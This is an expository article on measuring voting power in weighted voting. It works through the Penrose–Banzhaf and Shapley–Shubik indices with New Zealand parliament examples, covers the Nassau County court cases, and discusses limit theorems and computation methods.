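Even when every share becomes negligible, the ratios may fail to converge. In another of Napel's examples, one voter has a weight of 1 and all the others have 2. With four voters the total is 7, and any two of the larger voters have a majority. The small voter and one large voter together have only 3, so the small voter is a null player. With five voters the total is 9, and any three voters win, so the small voter is as powerful as the rest. As the assembly grows, the ratio of the small voter's power to a large one's alternates between 0 and 1 and never settles at 1/2, the ratio of their weights. This happens because all the other weights are even, which is also why Luxembourg was powerless in the Council of the European Economic Community.

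Ines Lindner and Moshé Machover proved Penrose's claim in special cases in 2004. In one set of conditions that Lindner gives, the quota is half the total weight, and the weights are whole numbers from a finite list. The weights that keep recurring as the assembly grows must also have no common divisor greater than 1. In the example above, only the weight 2 keeps recurring, so the theorem does not apply.

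Neyman proved a stronger result for the Shapley–Shubik index in *Renewal Theory For Sampling Without Replacement* (1982). The index is a voter's chance of being the one who brings a coalition's total weight up to the quota when voters join in random order. If all the weights are small and the quota is far from both zero and the total weight, this chance is roughly proportional to the voter's weight.

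Neyman (1988), in *Weighted Majority Games Have Asymptotic Value*, restates the theorem precisely. Let W be the total weight, w_max the largest single weight and φᵢ voter i's Shapley–Shubik index. For every ε > 0, however small, there is a number K such that

K w_max < q < W − K w_max implies Σ |φᵢ − wᵢ/W| < ε.

The quota can be anywhere as long as its distance from both zero and the total is many times the largest weight. The theorem limits the error summed over all voters, so one tiny voter can still have a power share far out of proportion to its weight, as the lone voter with a weight of 1 does. To rule this out, Lindner also requires that the voters with any given weight together keep more than a fixed share of the total.

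Nobody seems to have found a single theorem that covers assemblies both with and without dominant voters. According to *Mostly Sunny* (Kurz, Maaser and colleagues, 2018), a 2013 attempt by Leech misstated Lindner and Machover's results instead of generalizing them.

### Why the formula fails for seven parties

Lindner's rule of thumb is that power starts to follow weight at about 15 voters, as long as the weights are not too uneven. New Zealand's House has only seven parties, and the largest has eight times as many seats as the smallest. Neyman's theorem does not help much either. National has 40 seats and the quota is 64 seats below the total of 130, so K would have to be less than 1.6.

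For Opportunity, which has seven seats, the squared weights of the other six parties add up to 3,523. The approximation gives

7 × √(2 / (π × 3,523)) ≈ 0.094.

The exact value is 0.0625, so the formula overstates Opportunity's chance of being decisive by half. Opportunity is decisive when the others have between 59 and 65 yes votes. The other six parties can vote in 64 ways, and only four give a total in that range:

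- National, Greens and Te Pāti Māori, with 62
- National, ACT and New Zealand First, with 65
- Labour, Greens and New Zealand First, with 65
- Labour, ACT and New Zealand First, with 61

Four out of 64 is 0.0625. The normal curve would give about six combinations in the range, but it is unreliable here because, with so few parties, the totals are scattered unevenly.

The formula also gives Te Pāti Māori a lower chance than Opportunity because it has two fewer seats, although the two parties are interchangeable and both have a chance of 0.0625. Its figure for Te Pāti Māori, 0.067, is close only by luck. A party's voting power changes in jumps because seven parties, ranked by size and with a quota above half, can produce only 11,971 different games (Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues, 2019, *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games*).

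### Changing the quota

A different quota can change each party's power even if every party keeps the same seats. If three parties hold 48, 37 and 15 percent of the seats, quotas above half produce four possible games.

| Quota (percent) | Minimal winning coalitions | Largest party's chance of being decisive | Second largest | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50, up to 52 | Any two parties | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
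| Above 52, up to 63 | Largest with either of the others | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Above 63, up to 85 | Largest with second largest | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Above 85 | All three | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A higher quota does not consistently favour large or small parties. As the quota rises, the smallest party's chance of being decisive falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and then to zero, but it rises again when the quota is so high that a proposal needs every party's support. All parties then have equal power regardless of size. In the New Zealand House, each would be decisive once in 64 votes.

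Boratyn and colleagues describe the relationship between quota and power as highly erratic for fixed weights, but it becomes much smoother when they average over randomly drawn weights. Filmus, Oren and Soundararajan (2016), in *Shapley Values in Weighted Voting Games with Random Weights*, found a similar pattern for the Shapley–Shubik index. If ten groups' weights are drawn evenly from zero up to some maximum, the largest group has about 20 percent of the power on average for almost any quota that is not extreme. These averages could help someone choose a quota before an election, but they are of little use for a parliament whose seats are already known.

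In large assemblies the quota still affects how closely power follows weight. Lindner compares two voting rules designed for an EU Council of 27 members. Under the rule in the 2001 Treaty of Nice, each country's share of Penrose–Banzhaf power was within 10 percent of its share of the votes. Under an alternative with a quota closer to half, the difference was below 1 percent. Penrose's theorem is harder to prove for quotas other than half because the range in which a voter is decisive lies in the tail of the normal curve. The probability and the error of the approximation both shrink to zero there, so a proof must show that the error shrinks faster.

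Two of Boratyn's co-authors, Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski, had earlier looked for the quota that brings power shares closest to weights, which is not always half. In the normal approximation, this quota exceeds half the total weight by about one standard deviation of the yes total, where the main errors for large voters cancel out. For the Electoral College weights above, it would be about 320 votes instead of 270.

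In small assemblies, voting power can match seat share exactly, but only in special cases. If three parties have 60, 20 and 20 percent of the seats and a proposal needs two-thirds, their chances of being decisive are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, the same ratio as their seats. Under simple majority, the largest party would be a dictator.

There is one way to get exact proportionality with any weights, which is to draw the quota at random before each vote, with every value between 50 and 100 percent equally likely. Napel attributes this result to Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley. It can be checked from the table above, whose four rows cover 2, 11, 22 and 15 percentage points. The smallest party's average chance of being decisive is

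(2 × ½ + 11 × ¼ + 22 × 0 + 15 × ¼) / 50 = 0.15,

and the same calculation gives 0.37 and 0.48 for the others. A party is decisive when the quota lies between the others' yes total and that total plus its own weight, and a random quota is more likely to land in a wider gap. Napel knows of no assembly that votes this way.

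## The chance of deciding a vote: the Penrose–Banzhaf measure

The *Penrose–Banzhaf measure* is the chance that a group's vote decides the outcome when every division of the groups into yes and no votes is equally likely. It and the Shapley–Shubik index are the two standard measures of voting power. Both are *a priori*, meaning they depend only on the voting rule and not on what the groups want.

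To calculate it for one group, take every coalition of the other groups and check whether it loses by itself but wins when the group joins. Each coalition that does so is a *swing* for the group. With n groups there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions of the others, so the measure, often written ψ, is

ψᵢ = (number of swings for group i) / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

The measure gives every coalition the same weight, which amounts to assuming that each group decides by tossing a coin, independently of the others. Critics consider this assumption unrealistic.

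### Counting swings in the New Zealand House

The six parties other than New Zealand First can vote in 2⁶ = 64 ways. New Zealand First has 12 seats and a bill needs 66 votes, so the party is decisive when the others supply between 54 and 65. National and Labour together have 76, which is too many, and the other four parties have only 42, which is too few, so exactly one of the two must vote yes. The table lists the combinations that supply between 54 and 65 votes.

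| Others voting yes | Total with National | Total with Labour |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | 57 | (53, too few) |
| Greens, Opportunity | 64 | 60 |
| Greens, Te Pāti Māori | 62 | 58 |
| Greens, Opportunity, Te Pāti Māori | (69, too many) | 65 |
| ACT, Opportunity | 60 | 56 |
| ACT, Te Pāti Māori | 58 | 54 |
| ACT, Opportunity, Te Pāti Māori | 65 | 61 |

New Zealand First therefore has 12 swings, six with each large party, and its measure is 12/64.

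A quicker way to count a larger party's swings is to take the number of winning coalitions that include the party and subtract the number that don't. A coalition that wins without the party still wins when the party joins, so the subtraction removes every case in which the party makes no difference. National belongs to 48 of the 62 winning coalitions and is absent from 14, so it has 48 − 14 = 34 swings.

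| Party | Seats | Seat share | Swings out of 64 | Measure | Share of all swings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | 40 | 30.8% | 34 | 53.1% | 29.3% |
| Labour | 36 | 27.7% | 30 | 46.9% | 25.9% |
| Greens | 17 | 13.1% | 18 | 28.1% | 15.5% |
| ACT | 13 | 10.0% | 14 | 21.9% | 12.1% |
| New Zealand First | 12 | 9.2% | 12 | 18.8% | 10.3% |
| Opportunity | 7 | 5.4% | 4 | 6.3% | 3.4% |
| Te Pāti Māori | 5 | 3.8% | 4 | 6.3% | 3.4% |

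The last column shows each party's swings divided by the total for all seven parties, 116. This is the *normalised* measure, or Banzhaf index. Here it is fairly close to the seat shares, though the three middle-sized parties have a larger share of the power than of the seats, and the other four have a smaller one.

Opportunity has two more seats than Te Pāti Māori but no more voting power. The extra seats would matter only if some of the other five parties together had 59 or 60 seats, because Opportunity's seven seats would then complete a majority and Te Pāti Māori's five would not. No combination of those five parties has either total. The nearest totals are 57 (National and the Greens), where neither small party can complete a majority alone, and 61 (Labour, ACT and New Zealand First), where either can.

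### Power, success and luck

Penrose, who introduced the measure in 1946, started from the idea that a powerful group should get its way more often than a weak one. He looked at how often a group is on the winning side, which includes voting no on a proposal that fails.

A decisive group is always on the winning side, because the result follows its vote. When it is not decisive, the result is already settled, and a group that votes at random agrees with it half the time. The chance of success is therefore

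ψ + ½(1 − ψ) = ½ + ½ψ.

National is on the winning side 77 percent of the time, the Greens 64 percent, and Opportunity and Te Pāti Māori 53 percent each. Even a null player succeeds half the time, so success rates make differences in power look small. Under the 1958 rule in the Council of the European Economic Community, Felsenthal and Machover count 42 successes in 64 divisions for France, 38 for Belgium and 32 for Luxembourg, which was a null player. Penrose's measure subtracts one half from the success rate and doubles the result, so it runs from 0 for a null player to 1 for a dictator.

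The measure can also be read as the price of a vote. Felsenthal and Machover imagine someone who will gain a million pounds if a bill passes, will lose a million if it fails, and knows nothing about how the members will vote. To this person, control of one member's vote on the bill is worth ψ million pounds. In the New Zealand House, National's vote would be worth £531,250 and Opportunity's £62,500.

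The political theorist Brian Barry separated power from luck in 1980, in an article that asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. As Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, recount, Barry wrote

success = luck + decisiveness.

Luck is how often a member would get the result it wanted if it had no influence. If all divisions are equally likely, luck is ½ for everyone and decisiveness is ½ψ, so Barry's equation becomes Penrose's. But Barry also allowed some divisions to be more likely than others, and luck then differs from one member to another. For example, a null player succeeds every time if it always agrees with a dictator, and never if it always disagrees.

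Napel warns that the formula linking power to success holds only when all divisions are equally likely. Suppose that National, ACT and New Zealand First always vote together, while the other four parties still vote at random. ACT is then on the winning side 97 percent of the time, because the three lose only when they support a bill that all four of the others oppose. Yet the chance that ACT could change the result by switching its vote is still 7 in 32. The formula would put ACT's success at 61 percent, and the difference comes entirely from having partners who vote the same way. A party's record of votes won is therefore poor evidence of its power, especially if it belongs to a governing coalition.

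### The power to pass and the power to block

In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed separate measures of the power to pass proposals and the power to block them. The first, the *power of a collectivity to act*, describes the whole assembly and is the proportion of divisions in which a proposal passes. In the New Zealand House, a bill passes in 62 of the 128 possible divisions, or 48 percent.

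The other two describe a single member. The *power to prevent action* is the chance that a member is decisive, given that the proposal passes. National can defeat 34 of the 62 winning coalitions by leaving, so its power to prevent is 34/62, or 55 percent. The *power to initiate action* is the chance that a member is decisive, given that the proposal fails. National can turn 34 of the 66 losing coalitions into winning ones by joining, so its power to initiate is 34/66, or 52 percent.

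The same 34 swings appear in both fractions, since every swing pairs one losing coalition with one winning coalition. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure, 34/64, is their harmonic mean. Under simple majority rule about half of all divisions pass, so the three figures are nearly equal. Coleman's distinction matters much more when the quota is high. The next table compares a simple majority with a hypothetical rule requiring three-quarters of the House, or 98 votes, to pass a bill.

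| | 66 votes needed | 98 votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions that pass | 62 of 128 (48%) | 21 of 128 (16%) |
| National: Penrose–Banzhaf measure | 34/64 (53%) | 21/64 (33%) |
| National: power to prevent | 34/62 (55%) | 21/21 (100%) |
| National: power to initiate | 34/66 (52%) | 21/107 (20%) |
| Opportunity: Penrose–Banzhaf measure | 4/64 (6.3%) | 3/64 (4.7%) |
| Opportunity: power to prevent | 4/62 (6.5%) | 3/21 (14.3%) |
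| Opportunity: power to initiate | 4/66 (6.1%) | 3/107 (2.8%) |

With the higher quota, National becomes a veto player, because the other parties have only 90 seats. Its power to prevent rises to 100 percent, and Opportunity's more than doubles, while each party's power to initiate falls by more than half. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure falls for both parties, so it does not show that they have become better at blocking. A party would prefer the higher quota if it mainly wants to protect existing laws, and the lower one if it wants to change them.

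### Why shares of power can mislead

The normalised measure is suitable for comparing parties under the same rule. The Greens have four and a half times as many swings as Opportunity, so their normalised share is four and a half times as large. But the total number of swings depends on the rule, so comparing shares across rules can give the wrong answer.

Under the three-quarters rule, the seven parties have 67 swings between them instead of 116. Opportunity's normalised share rises from 3.4 to 4.5 percent and National's from 29.3 to 31.3 percent, although both are decisive less often, because the total number of swings falls by a larger proportion than either party's own.

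Felsenthal and Machover give a real case from the European Community. When Spain and Portugal joined in 1986, all ten existing members lost power in the Council, but Ireland's normalised share rose because Ireland lost less than most.

Normalising can make a group seem weaker when it takes over another group's votes. In an assembly with the rule [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], the first member is decisive in 33 of 64 cases. If it takes over one of the single votes, it has seven votes and is decisive in the equivalent of 34 in 64 cases. But its normalised share falls from 47.8 to 47.2 percent, because some other members also gain. Felsenthal and Machover discovered this kind of example in 1995 and concluded that the index was not a reasonable measure of power. Three years later they changed their minds and blamed the normalisation.

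The same problem may have affected research on parliaments. *The Distribution of Power in the Scandinavian Parliaments* (Laakso, 1981) rejected the Banzhaf index because its values across different decision rules went against "common sense". If these values were normalised, the problem may have come from comparing shares of different totals rather than from the underlying measure.

Adding different groups' powers also doesn't give the chance that at least one of them is decisive. National, Labour and the Greens are decisive in 34, 30 and 18 cases out of 64. These add up to 82/64, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1. The sum counts some divisions more than once because several parties can be decisive at the same time. For example, if only National and Labour support a bill, either could defeat it by changing its vote.

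Adding the members' measures also does not give the power of a bloc. Under the 1958 Council rule, France, Germany and Belgium had measures of 5/16, 5/16 and 3/16, which add up to 0.81. Felsenthal and Machover show that if the three had agreed always to vote together, their joint measure would have been 0.75. Such a pact replaces three independent votes with one, which creates a different game, so the measure has to be recalculated.

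### From Luther Martin to Nassau County

Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787, is the first person known to have tried to measure voting power. He feared that each state's members of the House of Representatives would vote as a bloc, which would give the large states more power than their share of the seats. In a 1788 pamphlet, he argued that power differed from weight and attempted a rough calculation. Felsenthal and Machover read his method as counting minimal winning coalitions.

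Martin was right in general, but Maryland had little reason to complain. If the 13 states had voted as blocs, the rule would have been [33; 10, 8, 8, 6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 1, 1], and Felsenthal and Machover found that each state's power would have been almost exactly proportional to its seats. Representatives from the same state did not in fact vote as a bloc, because party, region and economic interest divided representatives more than state borders did.

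Penrose was thinking about the newly founded United Nations, which many people hoped would become a world government. In the same 1946 paper he argued that nations in a world assembly should have voting power proportional to the square root of their number of voters. His first version of the measure was half the modern one, and he doubled it in a short book in 1952. Few people noticed the paper or the book. Over the next decades several researchers, including Coleman and Barry, reinvented parts of his work, and his name hardly appeared in the main literature on voting power until the late 1990s.

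John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, produced the most influential of these reinventions in 1965. The US Supreme Court had recently ruled that people's votes should count equally, as far as possible, when they elect legislatures. County boards in New York State often had one supervisor from each town, whatever its size. Weighted voting looked like an easy way to comply without redrawing boundaries. In *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*, Banzhaf argued that weights proportional to population could leave some towns with no power.

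His best-known example was Nassau County, on Long Island. In the usual textbook version, the board's rule was [16; 9, 9, 7, 3, 1, 1]. The town of Hempstead had two supervisors with nine votes each, North Hempstead had seven votes, Oyster Bay three, and Glen Cove and Long Beach one each. Any two of the three largest members could reach the 16 votes needed to pass a measure, but one of them with all three small members had at most 14. Oyster Bay, Glen Cove and Long Beach were therefore null players, meaning that their votes could never change a result.

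That version may have the quota wrong. By one account, Hempstead's population entitled it to 24 votes and a cap reduced its share to 18, but the board still required 19 votes to pass a measure, a majority of the 36 votes that existed before the cap. With a quota of 19, every member has some power. Oyster Bay is decisive in 9 of 32 cases, and each of the two smallest members is decisive in one. The example still shows how a rule can make some votes powerless, but it is weaker evidence that this happened to Nassau's voters.

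New York's highest court adopted Banzhaf's standard in 1967. Two other counties, Washington and Saratoga, had planned to give towns votes roughly in proportion to their population. In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors*, Chief Judge Fuld (1967) held that the test was a legislator's power to affect the passage of a law by voting, rather than the number of votes the legislator held. A plan that gave 60 percent of the votes to a legislator representing 60 percent of the people would be invalid, because that legislator would have all the power under a simple majority. The court required counties that wanted weighted voting to prove with computer analyses that power roughly matched population. Fuld also warned that such cases could drag the courts into a "mathematical quagmire".

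Nassau County spent much of the next 25 years in court. A court struck down the county's voting rule in 1968 because Hempstead had more than half the people but less than half the votes. In 1972 the board used a computer analysis to design a new rule, [71; 35, 35, 32, 23, 3, 2]. The quota was one more than Hempstead's 70 votes, so that the town could not run the county alone. The state's highest court upheld this plan in 1973. The board changed the rule again after the 1980 census.

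| Member | Votes in 1982 (65 needed) | Swings out of 32 (measure) |
|---|---|---|
| Hempstead, presiding supervisor | 30 | 15 (47%) |
| Hempstead, second supervisor | 28 | 13 (41%) |
| Oyster Bay | 22 | 11 (34%) |
| North Hempstead | 15 | 9 (28%) |
| Long Beach | 7 | 3 (9%) |
| Glen Cove | 6 | 1 (3%) |

The county added up the swings of Hempstead's two supervisors, 28 of the 52, and reported that the town had 54 percent of the power for 56 percent of the population. Eight residents who sued the county in 1991 objected that the two nearly always voted together. If they did, the county's sum did not measure Hempstead's power. As a bloc of 58 votes, Hempstead would be decisive in 14 of 16 cases. Glen Cove, one of the small towns that the county used its method to protect, would be a null player, since its six votes would bring Hempstead only to 64, while any other member alone could bring Hempstead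 to at least 65.

By this time the federal courts had turned against the measure. In *Board of Estimate v. Morris* (1989), the US Supreme Court refused to let "the theoretical Banzhaf Index" replace the simpler test of how many people each representative serves, because it thought the index ignored how legislatures work in practice. In *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs*, Judge Spatt (1993) relied on that decision to rule the county's weighted voting unconstitutional. Banzhaf had written to the court to say that the residents were right, though for the wrong reasons, and that the county had misapplied his method. Spatt also objected that most citizens could not understand how their representatives' votes counted. Better mathematics could have corrected the treatment of Hempstead but would not have met that objection.

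### How to calculate the measure

For a small assembly, a computer can check every coalition. Napel suggests listing them by counting in binary. For the New Zealand House, the numbers from 0 to 127 give every string of seven zeros and ones, with each digit standing for one party's vote. Each additional voter doubles the number of coalitions to check. The US Electoral College, with 50 states and the District of Columbia, has about 2.3 quadrillion.

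A *generating function* avoids listing them by grouping together all coalitions with the same total. Each voter with weight w contributes a factor 1 + xʷ, in which the 1 stands for a no vote and xʷ for a yes vote. To find Opportunity's swings, multiply the factors for the other six parties:

(1 + x⁴⁰)(1 + x³⁶)(1 + x¹⁷)(1 + x¹³)(1 + x¹²)(1 + x⁵).

Multiplying powers of x adds their exponents, so each term's exponent in the result is a possible yes total, and its coefficient is the number of coalitions with that total. Opportunity is decisive for totals from 59 to 65. The terms in that range are x⁶¹ + x⁶² + 2x⁶⁵, and their coefficients add up to 4, the number of swings in the table.

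The saving is large when many coalitions have the same total. The Electoral College has only 539 possible totals, from 0 to 538, so a computer can multiply in one state at a time and store at most 539 numbers. Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley first used the method for the Electoral College in 1962.

Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, found a faster way to do this for all voters at once. Their algorithm multiplies the factors for all the voters together, using the fast Fourier transform to speed up the multiplication. It then adds up the coefficients to get G(k), the number of coalitions with a total of k or less. For a voter with weight w, the number of swings is

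G(q − 1) − 2G(q − 1 − w) + 2G(q − 1 − 2w) − …,

which stops when the number in brackets would become negative. For National, this is G(65) − 2G(25). There are 66 coalitions with at most 65 seats and 16 with at most 25, so National has 66 − 32 = 34 swings.

The calculation for a heavy voter needs only a few terms, and voters with the same weight share one calculation. Computing the measure for the whole assembly therefore takes time proportional to n + q log q, while the best earlier methods took time proportional to nq. With 1,000 voters and a quota of a million, that is roughly 20 million steps instead of a billion, ignoring constant factors and counting arithmetic on very long numbers as one step. Kakimura and Terai divide by 2ⁿ instead of 2ⁿ⁻¹, so their values are half the usual ones.

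The new algorithm makes no practical difference for a parliament with seven parties, but it could help with large bodies whose members have many different weights, such as shareholders' meetings. Its running time still depends on the size of the quota. Computer scientists have proved that the general problem belongs to a class of problems for which they expect no efficient exact method, so very large weights remain difficult to handle.

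Even then, a computer can estimate a voter's chance of being decisive by sampling. It draws coalitions at random, checks whether the voter is decisive in each and uses the proportion of swings as the estimate. This requires only a way to tell whether a given coalition wins, so sampling also works for rules that no weights can reproduce. With 10,000 draws, the typical error is about half a percentage point for National and a quarter of a point for Opportunity. Opportunity's error is larger relative to its true value, 6.25 percent, so weak voters need more draws for the same relative accuracy. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

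## Power as a share of a prize: the Shapley–Shubik index and its rivals

A party that can change the result of a vote can often get something in return, such as a ministry, money for its region or a change to the bill. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure gives the chance that a party is in this position, but not what the position is worth. Many researchers use the Shapley–Shubik index to estimate that worth. Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik introduced the index in 1954 in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, which applied it to the US Congress and other bodies.

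### Counting orderings

Suppose groups join a coalition one at a time. The group whose votes first bring the total up to the quota is *pivotal*. The *Shapley–Shubik index* of a group, usually written φ, is the share of all orderings in which that group is pivotal. Every ordering has exactly one pivotal group, so the values add to 1.

New Zealand's seven parties can line up in 7! = 5,040 orders. Opportunity can turn four losing coalitions of three other parties into winning ones. For each coalition, those three parties can come before Opportunity in 3! = 6 orders and the remaining three can follow it in 6, which makes 36 orders. Opportunity is pivotal in 4 × 36 = 144 of the 5,040 orders, or 2.9 percent.

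The same reasoning gives a general formula. With n groups,

φᵢ = Σ s!(n − s − 1)! / n!,

where the sum runs over group i's swings and s is the number of other groups in each.

| Party | Seat share | Share of all swings | Orderings in which pivotal | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National | 30.8% | 29.3% | 1,572 | 31.2% |
| Labour | 27.7% | 25.9% | 1,404 | 27.9% |
| Greens | 13.1% | 15.5% | 732 | 14.5% |
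| ACT | 10.0% | 12.1% | 564 | 11.2% |
| New Zealand First | 9.2% | 10.3% | 480 | 9.5% |
| Opportunity | 5.4% | 3.4% | 144 | 2.9% |
| Te Pāti Māori | 3.8% | 3.4% | 144 | 2.9% |

The Penrose–Banzhaf measure counts the same swings but gives them all equal weight. The Shapley–Shubik formula gives a swing with three other parties a weight of 1/140, and a swing with one or five other parties a weight of 1/42. National has two swings weighted 1/42, one with Labour alone and one with the five parties other than Labour. All of Opportunity's swings have the lowest weight, 1/140.

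Both measures rank the parties in the same order. Napel notes that they do so in every weighted majority game, and that in other games they can disagree only about how to rank two voters when neither can always replace the other.

### The axiom that separates the two measures

Pradeep Dubey proved in 1975 that the Shapley–Shubik index is the only one that meets four conditions:

- *Anonymity*: a group's power depends on its role under the rule, not on its name.
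- *Null player*: a group that is never decisive has no power.
- *Transfer*: take any two rules for the same groups. Make a new rule under which a coalition must win under both of them, and another under which it is enough to win under either. Each group's power under the two new rules adds up to the same total as under the two original ones.
- *Efficiency*: the groups' values add up to 1.

The argument that these conditions fix the values starts with rules under which certain groups must all agree and nobody else matters. The others are null players and get zero. The groups that must agree have the same role, so by anonymity and efficiency they get 1/2 each if there are two and 1/3 each if there are three.

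The transfer condition extends these values to every other rule. Suppose groups A, B and C have 48, 37 and 15 percent of the seats. A gets 1/2 under a rule that requires A and B to agree, and 1/2 under a rule that requires A and C to agree. Only all three groups together can satisfy both rules, and a rule that requires all three gives A 1/3. If either pair is enough to win, A therefore gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. Simple majority also lets B and C win together. A gets zero under a rule that requires B and C to agree, and only all three groups together can satisfy both that rule and the either-pair rule. A's power under simple majority is therefore 2/3 + 0 − 1/3 = 1/3.

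The Penrose–Banzhaf measure also meets the first three conditions. Dubey and Shapley showed in 1979 that it results from replacing efficiency with the condition that the values sum to the total number of swings divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹. When three groups must agree, each then gets 1/4 instead of 1/3, and the steps above give A first 3/4 and finally 1/2.

Efficiency is thus the only axiom on which they differ. It is reasonable if the numbers represent shares of a fixed sum of money, which must add up to the whole sum, but not if they represent chances of being decisive, which need not add up to 1.

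### What the orderings could mean

Shapley and Shubik had in mind the order in which groups come to support a proposal, not the order in which they vote, which isn't random. In New Zealand, for example, the clerk always calls the largest party first. The most enthusiastic supporters come first, and others follow until there is a majority. The pivotal group is the least enthusiastic of those whose votes the proposal needs, so the proposal's sponsors have the most reason to offer that group concessions. If nothing is known about the issue, all orders of enthusiasm are equally likely.

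In *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, Machover finds this unconvincing and points out that Shapley and Shubik themselves regarded the queue as "just a convenient conceptual device". The story explains why the last group to join has a strong position, but not why it should get the whole prize and the earlier members nothing.

Parties can also be ordered by their preferred level of something, as in the public transport example. If these levels are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, every order is equally likely, and a party's index equals its chance of being the weighted median. The match is not quite exact in New Zealand, because in 576 of the 5,040 orderings the House splits 65–65 and two neighbouring parties are both weighted medians.

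Philip Straffin found an interpretation that needs no ordering. Suppose that all parties vote yes with the same unknown probability p, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A widely popular bill has a high p and an unpopular one has a low p. The chance that a particular set of s parties votes yes, while the remaining n − 1 − s parties other than i vote no, is

∫₀¹ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ dp = s!(n − s − 1)! / n!.

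This is the weight in the Shapley–Shubik formula. If each party's p is instead drawn separately, the parties vote like independent coin tosses, and the result is the Penrose–Banzhaf measure.

The two assumptions lead to very different votes. With a common p, the chance that none of the six other parties in the New Zealand House supports a bill is 1/7, the same as the chance that exactly three do. With separate values of p, the chances are 1/64 and 20/64 respectively.

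### A vote on a law and a vote on a budget

In 1971 James Coleman argued that the Shapley–Shubik index was wrong for most votes. An assembly usually decides whether to take an action whose consequences the winners cannot share out as they please. Coleman allowed for unusual cases, such as a party's nominating convention, where a successful candidate can reward supporting delegations.

Few researchers took up this criticism until 1998, when Felsenthal, Machover and William Zwicker developed it into a distinction between two kinds of voting power. *I-power* is a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes. *P-power* is a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winning coalition divides among its members. Felsenthal and Machover treat the Penrose–Banzhaf measure as the right measure of I-power and the Shapley–Shubik index as the best candidate for measuring P-power.

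An assembly of three groups, any two of which have a majority, votes on whether to lower the speed limit. The new limit would apply to everyone, however their representatives voted. A group that wants it has no reason to keep others out of the coalition and no way to reserve the benefits for its own side. Each group is decisive half the time. If all three groups had to agree instead, each would be decisive only a quarter of the time, so all of them would lose influence.

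Suppose that the same assembly has $60 million to divide among the groups' home regions. Two groups can split the money and leave the third with nothing. Before anyone knows which two will do so, each group can expect $20 million on average. Under unanimity, each can still expect $20 million, even though that rule halves each group's influence over the speed limit.

The two cases also differ under a secret ballot. Members can vote on the speed limit in secret without changing their chances of being decisive. But a deal to divide the money depends on knowing who kept their side of it, so Felsenthal and Machover conclude that P-power makes no sense when votes are secret.

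Many votes involve both. A budget sets taxes that everyone pays and also funds projects in particular places. A coalition agreement settles policies that affect the whole country and gives ministries only to the parties that sign it.

### Is the Shapley–Shubik index only about prizes?

Straffin's model contains no prize or bargaining, and it applies equally to secret votes. Machover accepts that it justifies the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of influence, but not of a priori influence, because it assumes that voters behave almost like clones. But both of Straffin's models start with voters' unknown probabilities of voting yes. One assumes that these are all the same and the other that they are unrelated, and it isn't obvious that someone who knows only the voting rule should prefer the second assumption.

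The median interpretation is also about influence over policy. If parliament chooses a tax rate, all the parties live with the same rate, and the index gives each party's chance of having its preferred rate adopted. The parties' chances add up to 1 because only one party's position can prevail. The interpretation requires that the options lie along a single scale and that no party is more likely than another to be at either end.

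The case for the index as a measure of prize shares is weaker than its wide use suggests. The index is a special case of the Shapley value, which Shapley introduced in 1953 to estimate what each player can expect from a game in which players form coalitions. He derived the value from axioms that a good theory of bargaining should satisfy. He also described a process that leads to it, in which players enter a room in random order and each receives what it adds to the players already there. In a vote, this is the queue again, with the whole prize going to the pivotal group. Felsenthal and Machover think that no convincing general theory of bargaining exists for more than two players, and that the index may eventually have to be abandoned.

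One of their reasons is the effect of adding a member with a veto. Suppose a bill passes only if the largest of three groups and at least one of the other two support it. The Shapley–Shubik values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, a ratio of 4 to 1 between the largest group and each of the others. If a president then gains a veto over every bill, the three groups still need one another in the same way, but their values become 5/12, 1/12 and 1/12, a ratio of 5 to 1. On the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, the ratio is 3 to 1 both before and after.

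### Other ways to divide the prize

Several rival indices are based on minimal winning coalitions, on the grounds that a coalition dividing a prize has no reason to give a share to members it doesn't need. Napel compares these indices in an assembly with the rule [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15]. It has five minimal winning coalitions: the 35-seat group with the 20-seat group, the 35-seat group with any two of the 15-seat groups (three possibilities), and the four smaller groups together.

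In 1978, John Deegan and Edward Packel proposed an index that treats all minimal winning coalitions as equally likely and splits the prize equally among each coalition's members. The 20-seat group gets half the prize in one of the five coalitions and a quarter in another, so its index is (1/2 + 1/4)/5 = 15 percent. The index for each 15-seat group is (1/3 + 1/3 + 1/4)/5 = 18.3 percent.

Manfred Holler's *public good index*, from 1982, assumes that every member of the coalition enjoys the whole benefit, so there is nothing to split. A group's score is the number of minimal winning coalitions it belongs to, divided by the sum of these counts for all groups. The counts here are 4, 2, 3, 3 and 3, which add up to 15.

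| | 35-seat group | 20-seat group | Each 15-seat group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all swings | 44.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% |
| Shapley–Shubik | 45.0% | 20.0% | 11.7% |
| Deegan–Packel | 30.0% | 15.0% | 18.3% |
| Holler | 26.7% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| Nucleolus | 37.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% |

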